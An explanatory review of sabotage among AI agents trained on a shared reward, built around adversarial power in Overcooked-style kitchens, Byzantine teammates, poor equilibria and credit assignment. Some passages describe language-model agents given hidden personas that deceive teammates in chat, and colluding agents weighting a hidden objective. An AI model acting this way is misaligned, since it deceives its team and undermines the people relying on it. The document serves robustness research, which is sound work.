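# Sabotage by a Teammate in Cooperative AI Tasks with a Shared Reward

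## What does it mean to sabotage a team that shares one reward?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several AI agents learn a joint task by trial and error. They are usually trained with a shared reward, a single number that is computed from the whole team's behavior and given to every agent. An agent sabotages such a team when its actions spoil its teammates' work, even though it receives the same reward as they do.

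Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built a small simulated kitchen in which one cook can sabotage the team. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. A valid soup holds three onions or three tomatoes, and each soup they deliver earns the team 20 points. Each cook has a distant private pot, and both can reach a nearer shared one. The team scores most when one cook uses the near pot and the other walks to its own. Suppose the onion cook has put two onions in the near pot, and the tomato cook drops in a tomato on the way to its private pot. Neither cook can remove an ingredient, so the mixture can no longer become either soup, and the team loses part of its output.

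### The formal setting

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov game. At each time step t, the world is in some state s. In the kitchen, the state covers where the cooks stand, what they carry and what each pot holds. Every agent i simultaneously chooses an action aᵢ, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) moves the world to its next state. Each agent then receives a reward Rᵢ(s, a). Li and Dennis set Rᵢ = Rⱼ for every pair of agents in their experiments, which makes the game fully cooperative, so all agents share a single reward function R.

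An agent's policy, written πᵢ, is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Both cooks see the whole kitchen. In many other tasks each agent sees only a part of the world, and the model then has a longer name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process or Dec-POMDP. In the version that Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out, a policy turns the agent's own history of observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. All agents aim to maximise the same expected return:

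J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π without an index stands for all the players' policies together, E for the average over chance events, and γ for a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, a soup worth 20 points delivered at step 50 adds about 12 points to the return.

The shared reward R depends on the state and on what everyone did, but it doesn't record who contributed what. If the tomato cook spoils the soup, R falls for both cooks, and nobody could tell from R alone who was responsible. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes this as the credit assignment problem: agents with a joint reward cannot precisely determine their own share in it. The problem first arose in small simulated worlds, but *COSAC* (2026) also finds a single team-level reward in pipelines of language models and tool-using agents.

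Some game theory helps to describe what training on J can settle on. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do:

πᵢ ∈ argmax Uᵢ(πᵢ′; π₋ᵢ)

where Uᵢ is agent i's own expected return, πᵢ′ ranges over the policies it could adopt, and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies. If the onion cook always uses the near pot, the tomato cook does best to walk to its private one. When every policy is a best response to the rest, the set is a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Under a shared reward the policies with the highest possible J always form a Nash equilibrium, because a gain for any one agent would push J above its maximum.

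A Nash equilibrium does not always give a team the highest shared reward. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without consulting each other. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever, or 0.9 if it is one particular lever, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing the 0.9 lever is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone gets nothing, but they would score more by both choosing any one of the other nine.

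Most cooperative agents learn through self-play, meaning that they train with the same partners with whom researchers then score them. The self-play score is simply J(π). Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. For two players, Wolski and colleagues define the cross-play score as

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²) ]

where the subscript gives the training run and the superscript the seat at the table, so the score averages the two ways of seating one agent from each run. In the lever game, Hu and colleagues' self-play pairs earned the full 1.0 with their own partners and failed entirely with agents from other runs, because each pair had settled on a lever arbitrarily.

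Self-play also limits the situations an agent practises in. On-policy situations arise when everyone follows the trained policies, while off-policy situations arise only after someone departs from them. (These terms have a different meaning when they describe learning algorithms.) In Li and Dennis's kitchen, the tomato cook standing beside the near pot holding a tomato is an on-policy situation, because its normal route leads there. A pot containing two onions and a tomato is off-policy, and the onion cook may never have learned what to do about it.

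### Overcooked-AI

That kitchen is a variant of Overcooked-AI, a research version of the video game *Overcooked*. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI. Two players put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each player then receives 20 points. Players can move in four directions, stand still, or "interact", which has a different effect depending on what they are facing. Carroll and colleagues counted the points earned over 400 time steps. Their five kitchen layouts pose different problems. For example, Cramped Room is so tight that players easily collide, and in Forced Coordination neither player can serve a dish alone.

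The original game had no wrong ingredient, because onions were the only ingredient. A cook could still do harm by holding on to a dish or blocking a teammate, since two players cannot occupy the same spot, a rule stated in the instructions for human players in *CooT* (2025). Cooks could spoil a soup once researchers added recipes. *NestRL* (2026) uses kitchens with six or twelve ingredients, and its agents still share all rewards. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) draws a recipe of three ingredients at the start of each episode, awards 20 points for a correct delivery and can deduct 20 for a wrong one. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) puts four language-model agents in a kitchen with a chat channel for 180 seconds, with at most 250 actions, and the game discards any incorrect mix. A measurement of the damage from one wrong ingredient therefore applies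 only to the kitchen where it was made.

Gessler and colleagues also measured how well separately trained cooks work together in the original layouts, using ten training runs for each. In Cramped Room the choice of partner hardly mattered, with an average of 259 points in self-play and 257 in cross-play. In Coordination Ring the score fell from 214 to 96, and in Counter Circuit from 163 to 59. Most of this loss came from unfamiliar situations. When the researchers let training episodes start from states collected across different pairings, cross-play in Counter Circuit rose to 140, although the agents still trained only with their own partners. None of these cooks was a saboteur, yet slight differences in timing or movement were enough to leave some partners helpless, which suggests how much damage a deliberately chosen bad action might do.

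### Sabotage, error, miscoordination and free-riding

An adversarial deviation is an action that departs from an agent's trained policy and lowers what its teammates achieve. More exactly, agent j takes an action in state s other than the one its policy prescribes, and this reduces the sum of teammate i's reward at that step and i's expected return from then on. Li and Dennis measure j's adversarial power over i as the largest such drop j could cause in a single step. A saboteur is any agent that makes adversarial deviations, whatever the cause. The word doesn't imply intention, which would be hard to identify in a small neural network.

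Honest error differs from sabotage in that the agent is still following its trained policy, which happens to be bad for the situation. Gessler and colleagues saw this in publicly available Overcooked agents. When human players left plates on several counters, some agents stood still in a corner or kept putting down and picking up the same onion. The size of the loss does not distinguish error from sabotage, as two small decision trees from Carroll and colleagues illustrate. In the competitive tree, an AI player that expected 3 points gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative tree, it expects 8 points but gets 1, the worst outcome available, when its partner blunders.

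Miscoordination is a clash between habits that would each work with the right partner. Robots that must avoid collisions may learn in self-play to swerve left or to swerve right, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) notes that robots from independent training runs would then crash half the time. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a cook in a kitchen where both onion and tomato soup earned points but the tomatoes were far away. All its training partners had settled on onion soup, so it learned to make only that. When paired with a human who fetched tomatoes, it kept adding onions, and the two produced worthless mixtures. The tomato cook's sabotage leaves the same result in the pot, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the agent was trained to do, and with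 whom.

Free-riding, which researchers often call the lazy-agent problem, means leaving the effort to teammates while still collecting the shared reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains how training can produce it. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's experiments tend to disrupt the first, so the second is discouraged from exploring and may end up doing nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports lazy agents in teams of language models too. A partner can sometimes pick up the work a free-rider leaves undone, but a saboteur ruins or blocks work the partner is doing. A rough test for sabotage is whether the team would do better without that member. The test fails in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where an idle cook stops every delivery and so does as much harm as the worst saboteur could.

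Research on human workplaces uses categories such as social loafers, free-riders and deviant workers. Heo and colleagues review these categories but decline to apply them to language-model agents, arguing that they depend on social and cognitive mechanisms the agents do not share. That seems right, and it is a reason to define sabotage by actions and their effects.

### What can turn a teammate into a saboteur

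Li and Dennis list system failure, adversarial attack and changed incentives. A hardware or software fault can make a robot act at random. An outsider who takes control of the robot can choose the most damaging action and when to take it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, cover both cases with the idea of a Byzantine teammate, which keeps acting but may do anything, including the worst possible action, while the others do not know which member it is. In their model, every agent has a hidden type, 0 or 1, fixed at the start of an episode. If the type is 1, an adversary's action replaces the one the agent's own policy chose. They contrast this with the related field of ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must work with strangers who share its goal.

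An agent's incentives can change after training even without a fault or an intruder. If the tomato cook began to earn points for tomato soups alone, the onions in the near pot would only get in its way.

Agents built on language models bring in another cause, hidden instructions. Heo and colleagues appended a secret persona to one cook's prompt. In one version the cook promises in the chat to look after the pot and then goes off to do something else. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, give a formula for such divided loyalties. The agent behaves as if it were maximising

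(1 − λ) Fₙ + λ F_c

where Fₙ is the team's official objective, F_c a hidden one, and λ the weight on the hidden one, from 0 for a loyal agent to 1 for one that ignores the team. They keep two values of λ apart: the one an agent's instructions specify, and the one its conduct reveals. Their subject is collusion between two or more agents, but the distinction works equally well for one.

It also helps in interpreting experiments, because evidence of one kind of harm is weak support for claims about another. A calculation of adversarial power estimates the harm an agent could do. When a researcher plants a persona or replaces an agent's actions, the specified λ is in effect above zero, and the experiment shows harm the agent was made to do. An agent has done harm without being told to only when the specified λ is zero and the observed λ is not.

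Finally, an agent may learn a harmful habit during training. The definition fits this case badly because the harmful action is part of the trained policy and doesn't depart from it. Changing the baseline solves this problem. Nakamura and colleagues measure the shortfall against the same system's result when no agents collude, and one can similarly compare a cook that has learned a bad habit with one trained without it.

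### Why study it at all?

Under a truly shared reward, Uᵢ and Uⱼ are the same quantity, so a saboteur who makes a partner lose 20 points loses 20 points too. An agent that maximised J and correctly foresaw the consequences would never spoil the soup. This raises the question of whether the problem exists only in experiments where somebody plants a saboteur.

The argument is valid, but it depends on three conditions: the agent's own policy chooses the actions, the reward is still the shared one, and training has found the right action for the situation at hand. Malfunction and takeover remove the first condition, while changed incentives and hidden instructions remove the second. The third is doubtful even in a healthy team, because training shapes behaviour mainly in the situations it covers. Training can also leave agents vulnerable to others. In some of the games in *Scalable Evaluation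 of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), agents trained on a reward shared across the group had learned only how to cooperate, and selfish strangers could exploit them. Li and Dennis conclude from the variety of causes that limiting the damage any one member can do gives a team some protection against all of them, including those its designers did not foresee.

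## How much harm can one wrong ingredient do?

Li and Dennis calculate adversarial power, the largest loss that agent j could cause agent i in a single step, by comparing two possible futures. In one, every agent follows its trained policy throughout. In the other, j takes the action that is worst for i at the current step and then returns to its trained policy.

### Adversarial power as a formula

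For a state s and trained policies π, the power of j over i is

power(i, j | s, π) = r + E[Uᵢ(s′, π)] − min over aⱼ of { r(aⱼ) + E[Uᵢ(s′(aⱼ), π)] }

The part before the minus sign describes normal play. Here r is the reward that i receives at this step when everyone acts as trained, s′ is the state that follows, and Uᵢ(s′, π) is i's return from that state until the end of the episode. In the part after the minus sign, j takes some action aⱼ while everyone else acts as trained. Agent i then receives r(aⱼ), and the game moves to the state s′(aⱼ). The minimum runs over every action open to j and picks out the one that leaves i with the least. It is enough to check definite actions, because if j chose at random among several, the average result could not be worse than the worst of them. (The definition omits the discount factor, but Li and Dennis's algorithm multiplies the future return by γ.)

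Both parts use the same π. After the deviation, all the agents, including j, return to their trained policies, even if they never encountered the resulting state in training. Adversarial power therefore depends on both the action and how well the team recovers from it. If the near pot is spoiled, the team loses less reward when the onion cook moves to its private pot than when it stays at the spoiled one.

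In a small game from the same paper, two players each choose X, Y or Z once. If both choose X, each earns 3 points. If one switches to Z, both get nothing, so each has a power of 3 − 0 = 3 over the other. A player who chooses Y earns 2 points whatever the other does, so the other has no power over that player. The harm a teammate can do therefore depends partly on the potential victim, who can give up a point to be safe.

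An agent can have zero power over a teammate even when its presence harms that teammate. In another of their examples, Li and Dennis describe a game in which the second player loses 8, 9 or 10 points depending only on its own choice. The first player has no power over the second because all its actions are equally bad for the second. The same would be true if i lost exactly 10 points whatever j did, since the formula measures only the difference that j's choice makes. Similarly, a cook that is equally in the way wherever it stands would have no power over its teammate.

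If j's trained policy already takes the worst action for i, the two terms in the subtraction are equal and the adversarial power is again zero. A cook that had learned in training to put tomatoes into onion soup would be measured as harmless whenever it did so. Adversarial power measures how far a team could fall below its usual performance, so it can't show that the usual performance is already bad.

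Because the cooks share a reward, the tomato cook's power over the onion cook is the amount by which it could lower their score, either by spoiling the onion cook's soup or by neglecting its own. If the tomato cook pauses for one step and its last soup isn't ready before the episode ends, all the lost points count toward that power, even though it didn't interfere with the onion cook's work.

Some other measures also count the good that one agent can do another. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) measures how much one player's expected payoff changes as another player's attitude towards it goes from pure harm to pure favouritism, with a value of 1 for complete control. A cook that could double its partner's output but not lower it would have power by this measure but none by Li and Dennis's. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested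 Agents*, take the return a player can expect after another agent's actual action and subtract the average over the actions that agent's policy might have chosen. This score can be positive or negative, and adversarial power, as they describe it, corresponds to its lowest possible value. The harm-only measure seems better for studying sabotage. It still counts any help that a partner normally gives, because the partner could withhold it.

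### The Close-Pot-Far-Pot kitchen

Li and Dennis call their kitchen, with its shared near pot and two distant private ones, Close-Pot-Far-Pot. An episode lasts 105 steps. At 20 points a soup, the onion cook and the tomato cook can divide the work in three ways:

| Strategy | Soups | Points before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooks work at the near pot as an assembly line | 7 | 140 |
| One cook uses the near pot, the other its private pot | 9 | 180 |
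| Each cook uses its private pot | 8 | 160 |

When the cooks use only private pots, neither can put anything into the other's soup, but the team makes one fewer soup. The assembly line makes the fewest soups, and each one depends on both cooks.

In the nine-soup strategy, the danger comes from the walking cook's route. Suppose the onion cook has the near pot. To reach its private pot, the tomato cook must move up and then turn right. Between these two moves, it faces the near pot while holding a tomato. If it chooses "interact" instead of turning, that single change to normal play puts the tomato in with the onions.

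Li and Dennis trained cooks on the task reward alone in five runs. The average return was 104.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. The paper does not state the discount factor, but with γ = 0.99, nine soups delivered at regular intervals would come to about 105 points, compared with 180 without discounting. The cooks had evidently found the most productive strategy.

To measure power, the researchers tried every action a cook could take at a given step, played each resulting situation out to the end with the trained policies, and kept the lowest return. With six actions, two cooks and 105 steps, one episode can require 1,260 playouts. This was so slow that they did it only once every several hundred rounds of training. Over a whole episode, the power over one cook added up to 217.1 (standard deviation 47.9), and over the other to 203.8 (standard deviation 26.1).

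Both sums are about twice the return, although a teammate can't destroy more soup than the team makes. They are so large because power is calculated separately at each step, assuming nothing has gone wrong earlier in the episode. Suppose the near pot holds two onions and the tomato cook faces it for three steps with a tomato in its hands. If spoiling the pot loses the team one soup, the cook's power is 20 at each step, ignoring discounting. The sum is 60, even though the cook could spoil that soup only once. An early deviation may also delay several later soups, and those same soups can count again at later steps.

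The sum, 217, is best read as a team's total exposure during an episode. It averages about two points a step over 105 steps, or a tenth of a soup's value. The total doesn't show whether the danger is spread evenly or concentrated in a few moments like the one in front of the near pot.

The five runs produced nearly identical returns, but exposure varied a good deal between them. A researcher could not have told from the scores alone which pairs of cooks were more exposed.

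All of this is harm that an agent could do. Li and Dennis found the deviations by search, and they injected such deviations into training for one of their remedies. They report no case in which a cook trained on the task reward chose to spoil a soup. The high return also suggests that the trained cooks repeatedly passed the near pot without dropping anything into it.

The measurement requires a simulator that researchers can reset to the same moment and rerun with a different action. Resetting is easy in a small kitchen but hard with physical robots. Trying every action also becomes impractical when there are many. Li and Dennis therefore trained a second network to predict the most harmful action. In front of the near pot, that action is "interact", but the network learned this poorly unless they adjusted its reward for how much the team could still expect to earn. A learned saboteur may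 therefore miss the worst action, which would make the estimate of power too low.

### When mixing causes an explosion

In Close-Pot-Far-Pot, a deviation can at most stop the team from earning more points, because the game never deducts any. Li and Dennis consider the consequences there modest. The same mistake can do far more harm under different scoring rules. The optional 20-point deduction in Gessler and colleagues' kitchen slightly increases the possible harm, but it applies only if a cook delivers the wrong soup.

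Li and Dennis's second layout, Explosion, uses the same kitchen, but the ingredients stand for chemicals and the pots for test tubes. Mixing two different chemicals immediately incurs a much larger penalty of 100,000 points, as much as 5,000 soups would earn.

Agents trained on the task reward alone had an average return of 104.7 in this version, almost the same as before. The episodes behind that average can't have included an explosion, since even one would have pushed it far below zero. Yet the summed power was 139,950 over one agent and 242,364 over the other, with standard deviations of 171,647 and 182,484 over five runs.

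The spread is so wide that neither average describes a typical run. Li and Dennis attribute most of it to the agents changing roles between runs. Whichever agent used the shared test tube was exposed to its partner's mistakes, and that agent was not the same in every run. An average of 140,000 with a standard deviation of 172,000 is about what two runs near 350,000 and three near zero would produce. The figures are good evidence that these teams ran a very large risk, but five runs are too few to conclude that one agent was generally more exposed than the other.

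The nine-soup strategy earns one more soup per episode than working at private pots. By a rough calculation, if the penalty for a spoiled pot is one soup, the strategy is worth the risk unless the partner spoils the pot in every episode. If the penalty is 100,000 points, it is worth the risk only if the partner does so less than once in 5,000 episodes. Judging by their returns, the agents trained on the task reward used the same strategy in both kitchens, while agents trained with one of Li and Dennis's own methods gave up about a tenth of the reward to avoid the risk.

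### Longer attacks, messages and larger teams

The formula covers a deviation of one step, but some forms of sabotage take longer. A cook that stands in a narrow passage for one step may delay its partner by only a step, so its power is small. If it stays there for the rest of the episode, it may stop the partner's work. Similarly, a tomato cook two steps away from the near pot can't spoil the soup with a single action, but it could with three.

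Adding up the power at every step doesn't solve this problem, because the sum covers only the course of normal play. A persistent saboteur leaves that course with its first deviation, and may then reach situations where it can do far more damage than it could in normal play. Li and Dennis name deviations over several steps as a subject for future work.

*MAGIC* (2026) describes a way to follow the effects of an action for longer. Starting from the same moment, it plays out one branch with the agent's actual action and another with a different action, then compares what happens to the teammates. This can detect the benefit of an action such as giving way, which helps a teammate only later. The method is meant to reward cooperation, but the paper warns that an agent can strongly affect its teammates and still lower the team's return. In *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial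 Budget Constraints* (2025), a component called the Switcher learns which agent to make malfunction, and when, to disrupt the team most.

If agents can talk, a saboteur may be able to do harm through messages alone, without touching the pot. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, adapt the formula by replacing j's worst action with its worst message. They compare i's expected reward after the message j would normally send with its expected reward after the most damaging one. Unlike a tomato in the pot, which changes the situation itself, a message changes what i believes about the situation. If a game already treats messages as actions, Li and Dennis's formula covers them. Piazza and colleagues also point out that messages that are harmless individually may be misleading in combination, which a check of one sender at a time would miss.

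In teams of more than two, a pairwise measure leaves open how to combine several teammates' power over one agent. Li and Dennis take the average but don't settle which method is best. Their Coin Division game shows how an average can be misleading. One agent divides five coins among bins that belong to different groups of agents. Each member of a group earns the number of coins in the group's bin times the group's size, but if any member rejects the coins, the whole group gets nothing from that bin.

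Suppose the divider puts all five coins into a bin it shares with one other agent, and each of them earns 10 points if both accept. Li and Dennis assume that the other agents accept 90% of the time, so the divider can expect 9 points. Its partner could reduce this to zero, so the partner's power over the divider is 9. The two remaining agents can't affect that bin, so they have no power over the divider, and the average across the three agents is 3. The largest of the three values is a better guide than the average to what one saboteur could do.

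## Why does training on a shared reward not rule sabotage out?

Sabotage among human colleagues often has an obvious motive, because many employers reward people for outdoing each other. Suppose the more productive of two workers gets a bonus of 10. A worker who spoils the other's output, and so raises their own chance of the bonus from 50% to 70%, gains 2 on average, however much the employer loses. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when rewards depend on such comparisons, narrowing the differences in pay reduces uncooperative behaviour. A shared reward removes those differences entirely, so no agent can earn more than a teammate, and a saboteur loses exactly as much reward as its victim.

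The policies with the highest expected return J also form a Nash equilibrium, so at that optimum no agent can gain by harming the team. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, adds that when all agents receive the same payoff, an agent that improves its own result improves everyone else's too. If the agents change their behaviour one at a time, and only when the score rises, they therefore cannot cycle through the same strategies as players of rock-paper-scissors can. In a finite game they must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

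These guarantees leave five gaps, which concern how much the team depends on each member, what agents do in situations they never practised, which equilibrium they reach, whose action caused a loss, and what happens once training is over.

### A kitchen with four outcomes

A small game makes the gaps easier to see. One cook decides whether to use the shared pot or its own private pot. Its partner decides whether to put the right or the wrong ingredient in the shared pot. Both receive the same reward, the number of soups the team makes:

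| | Partner adds the right ingredient | Partner adds the wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Cook uses the shared pot | 9 | 6 |
| Cook uses its private pot | 8 | 8 |

The 9 and the 8 follow the soup counts in Li and Dennis's kitchen. The 6 is an assumed figure.

The team does best with the shared pot and the right ingredient. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, since the score would fall to 8 if only the cook switched and to 6 if only the partner switched.

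The private pot with the wrong ingredient is an equilibrium too. The wrong ingredient goes into a pot that nobody is using, so it costs nothing, and the partner has no reason to change. The cook has no reason to change either, because moving to the shared pot would give 6. (The private pot with the right ingredient is not an equilibrium, because the cook could move to the shared pot and raise the score to 9.)

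Now suppose the partner adds the wrong ingredient with probability p. The shared pot then yields an average of

9(1 − p) + 6p = 9 − 3p

soups, which is more than 8 only if p is below one third. Above that, the cook should use its private pot.

### Efficient teams depend on their members

During training, the cook learns the best response to the partner it has. If that partner nearly always adds the right ingredient, the shared pot yields almost 9 soups and the private pot yields 8, so the cook learns to use the shared pot. This gains one soup but puts three at risk, and training gives that risk almost no weight because the expected return weights each outcome by how often it occurs.

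Agents make mistakes in training because they try random actions to learn. If a partner chose the wrong ingredient 5% of the time, the average would fall only to 8.85, and the cook would still learn to depend on the partner.

The danger grows with the number of agents that must all do their part. Li and Dennis give the example of an assembly line, which is more efficient than working alone because its members specialise, but any one of them can halt it. Suppose a line has five members and each fails in 2% of episodes, stopping the line for the whole episode. The line then runs in about 90% of episodes. To outperform five agents who work alone and fail equally often, it must produce about 8% more than they do when nobody fails. But if nobody fails in training, an advantage of 1% is enough for the agents to learn to work as an assembly line.

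A shared reward can teach agents not to rely on each other if doing so often lowers the reward in training. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers who must each choose one of two doors. Each receives a private signal that points to the victim's door 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose correctly and −10 if both choose wrongly, and they receive a penalty if they split up. If both follow their signals, they split up 32% of the time. With a penalty of 2, following the signals is the best policy and scores 5.36 on average. With a penalty of 20, it scores −0.4, and the rescuers do better to ignore their signals and always go to the same door, which scores 0 on average. The shared reward favors this caution because rescuers who follow their signals are penalized in about a third of episodes. A partner's breakdown that never happens in training doesn't lower the reward there,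 so it doesn't teach agents the same caution.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, also find that standard training produces policies that fail with new partners. They blame this partly on a lack of robustness to changes in a partner's behaviour and partly on free-riding.

### Situations that training never reaches

Many training methods adjust a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise the expected return fastest. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, give the simplest version:

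g = E[ Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the action the agent took in state sₜ, and Rₜ is the return it then received. Moving the policy along the gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes that action more likely, so a high return reinforces the actions that preceded it. The average E covers only the states the agents reach, so a state they never reach contributes nothing to g.

Finding the policies with the highest J would not solve this. Suppose the cook and its partner always make nine soups together, and the partner never adds the wrong ingredient. J is then the same whether the cook would respond to a spoiled pot by moving to its private one or by standing still. Game theorists have a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires good play from every point where the game could resume, including points the players never reach. Garrido-Merchán equates it with the principle of optimality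 in single-agent learning, which requires a policy to be best from every state. Maximising J from the usual starting position doesn't guarantee that.

In practice, behaviour in unvisited states isn't completely arbitrary. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so what it learns in one state affects its behaviour in others, sometimes usefully. Random exploration also takes agents into some unusual states, though less often as they settle on a policy.

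Gessler and colleagues devised a game in which this is the only difficulty. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal. The other player, Bob, sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The players don't need to agree on a button, because Bob can read the answer from any bulb. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs separately, each pair succeeded together but failed with players from other pairs. Each Bob had learned the answer only for the buttons his partner pressed. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

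The same remedy helped in Overcooked, where the researchers added starting states collected from different pairings of agents. In the Forced Coordination layout, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8. But these states all came from agents that were trying to make soup, so they would include few of the situations a saboteur could create.

Agents can also fail in unusual states without a new partner. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for such failures by comparing how much reward each agent predicts from the same starting state. Agents that share a reward should predict roughly the same amount, so if one predicts 100 and another 20, at least one is badly wrong. In most configurations tested across four benchmark environments, starting states with large disagreements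 led to more failures than states chosen by random or genetic search.

These failures show that agents can fail a partner without being instructed to. They are much weaker evidence of sabotage, because nothing in these experiments suggests that agents in unfamiliar states tend to choose the most harmful action. The more immediate danger is that a saboteur's teammates won't have learned how to recover from the sabotage.

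### Harmful habits at equilibrium

Once the team has settled into a routine where the cook uses its private pot and the partner chooses the wrong ingredient, it makes eight soups, and the partner's bad habit can't be detected from the score. Measuring adversarial power doesn't help either, because the partner's choice of ingredient has no effect while the cook stays at its private pot.

The habit becomes harmful when a cook from a team that uses the shared pot replaces the original one. The new pair makes six soups, while the two original teams made eight and nine. That is three fewer than the team would make with a partner that had learned to add the right ingredient.

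Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed how learners can end up at a poor equilibrium. In one of their games, two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff:

| | B chooses 0 | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses 0 | 10 | 0 | k |
| A chooses 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A chooses 2 | k | 0 | 10 |

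When the agents aim for different high payoffs, both receive the penalty k, which is zero or negative. Both outcomes with a payoff of 10 are equilibria, but so is the middle outcome, with a payoff of 2.

If B is still choosing at random, A earns an average of (10 + k)/3 from action 0 or 2 and 2/3 from action 1, so action 1 has the higher average whenever k is below −8. At k = −100, actions 0 and 2 each average −30. B faces the same averages, so both agents start to choose action 1 more often, and each then gives the other a reason to keep choosing it. Over 100 trials at each penalty, Claus and Boutilier found that the agents reached a payoff of 10 less often as the penalty grew.

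A second game shows the limits of improving one step at a time. Its best outcome is worth 11 and another equilibrium is worth 7, but if one agent plays its part of the first and the other plays its part of the second, the payoff is -30. The learners began with a pair of actions worth 5. One agent changed its action and raised the payoff to 6, then the other changed and raised it to 7. They stayed there because reaching 11 would have required both to change at once. Claus and Boutilier proved that under suitable conditions, including exploration that gradually fades, both learning methods they studied converge to an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

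Such losses have no upper limit in theory. Garrido-Merchán proves this with a game in which two agents each receive 0 if both choose the first action, K if both choose the second, and a penalty if their choices differ. When both choose the first action, neither gains by switching on its own, however large K is. Garrido-Merchán adds that, under a wide range of conditions, agents that explore and learn independently end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one that is safer for an agent unsure what its partner will do.

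This is compatible with the tendency to depend on partners because the two pressures act at different times. Early in training, a partner's random actions make depending on it seem risky. Once the partner has become predictable, depending on it increases the reward.

In the kitchen, an early bad habit would probably not last. If both cooks start by choosing at random, the shared pot averages 7.5 soups against 8 for the private one, which pushes the first cook towards its private pot. The partner averages 8.5 soups when it picks the right ingredient and 7 when it picks the wrong one, so its incentive to improve is three times as strong as the first cook's incentive to switch. If they learn at similar speeds, the partner's error rate should fall below one third before the first cook gives up on the shared pot.

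If the cook learns much faster, though, the partner loses most of its incentive to improve. When the cook uses the shared pot in only 1% of episodes, the wrong ingredient reduces output by just 0.03 soups on average. Continued exploration would still correct the partner's habit eventually, but nothing corrects it once exploration stops. Game theorists say this equilibrium is not "trembling-hand perfect", meaning that it does not survive small random mistakes.

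Researchers are still working on this problem. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, by Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), points out that existing proofs of convergence near a stable equilibrium do not show which equilibrium the agents will reach. They show that, under certain conditions, an agent is more likely to reach a chosen set of equilibria if its updates account for how its behaviour affects its peers' learning. *DICE* (2026) reports that teams of language models also persistently settle on worse equilibria than they could have reached. A team that picks an equilibrium one soup worse in a fifth of its episodes loses about 20 soups per hundred episodes.

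### One score for the whole team

A shared score doesn't show which agent caused a loss. This credit assignment problem makes it harder for agents to learn, as well as harder to assign blame. Foerster and colleagues explain that the signal each agent receives becomes very noisy when its teammates are also exploring, especially in large teams. Suppose ten agents each choose at random between two actions, one that raises the score by a point and one that lowers it by a point. The other nine agents' choices alone give the score a standard deviation of 3 points, so an agent would need a few dozen episodes to be reasonably sure which of its own actions was better.

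A common remedy is to give each agent a difference reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this as the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. In practice, researchers often replace the agent's action with a default action instead of removing the agent:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (cᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

Here cᵢ is agent i's default action, and a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. Suppose the kitchen made six soups. If the partner's default is the right ingredient, which would have led to nine soups, the partner's difference reward is 6 − 9 = −3. If the cook's default is the private pot, which would have led to eight, the cook's difference reward is 6 − 8 = −2. Both are negative because either agent could have avoided part of the loss. A difference reward therefore measures how much an agent's choice changed the shared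 reward compared with its default, but it doesn't identify the saboteur.

A difference reward also does not remove the bad equilibrium. When the cook is at its private pot, the partner gets a difference reward of 8 − 8 = 0 whichever ingredient it adds. Garrido-Merchán proves more generally that difference rewards have the same pure Nash equilibria (those in which no agent chooses at random) as the original shared reward.

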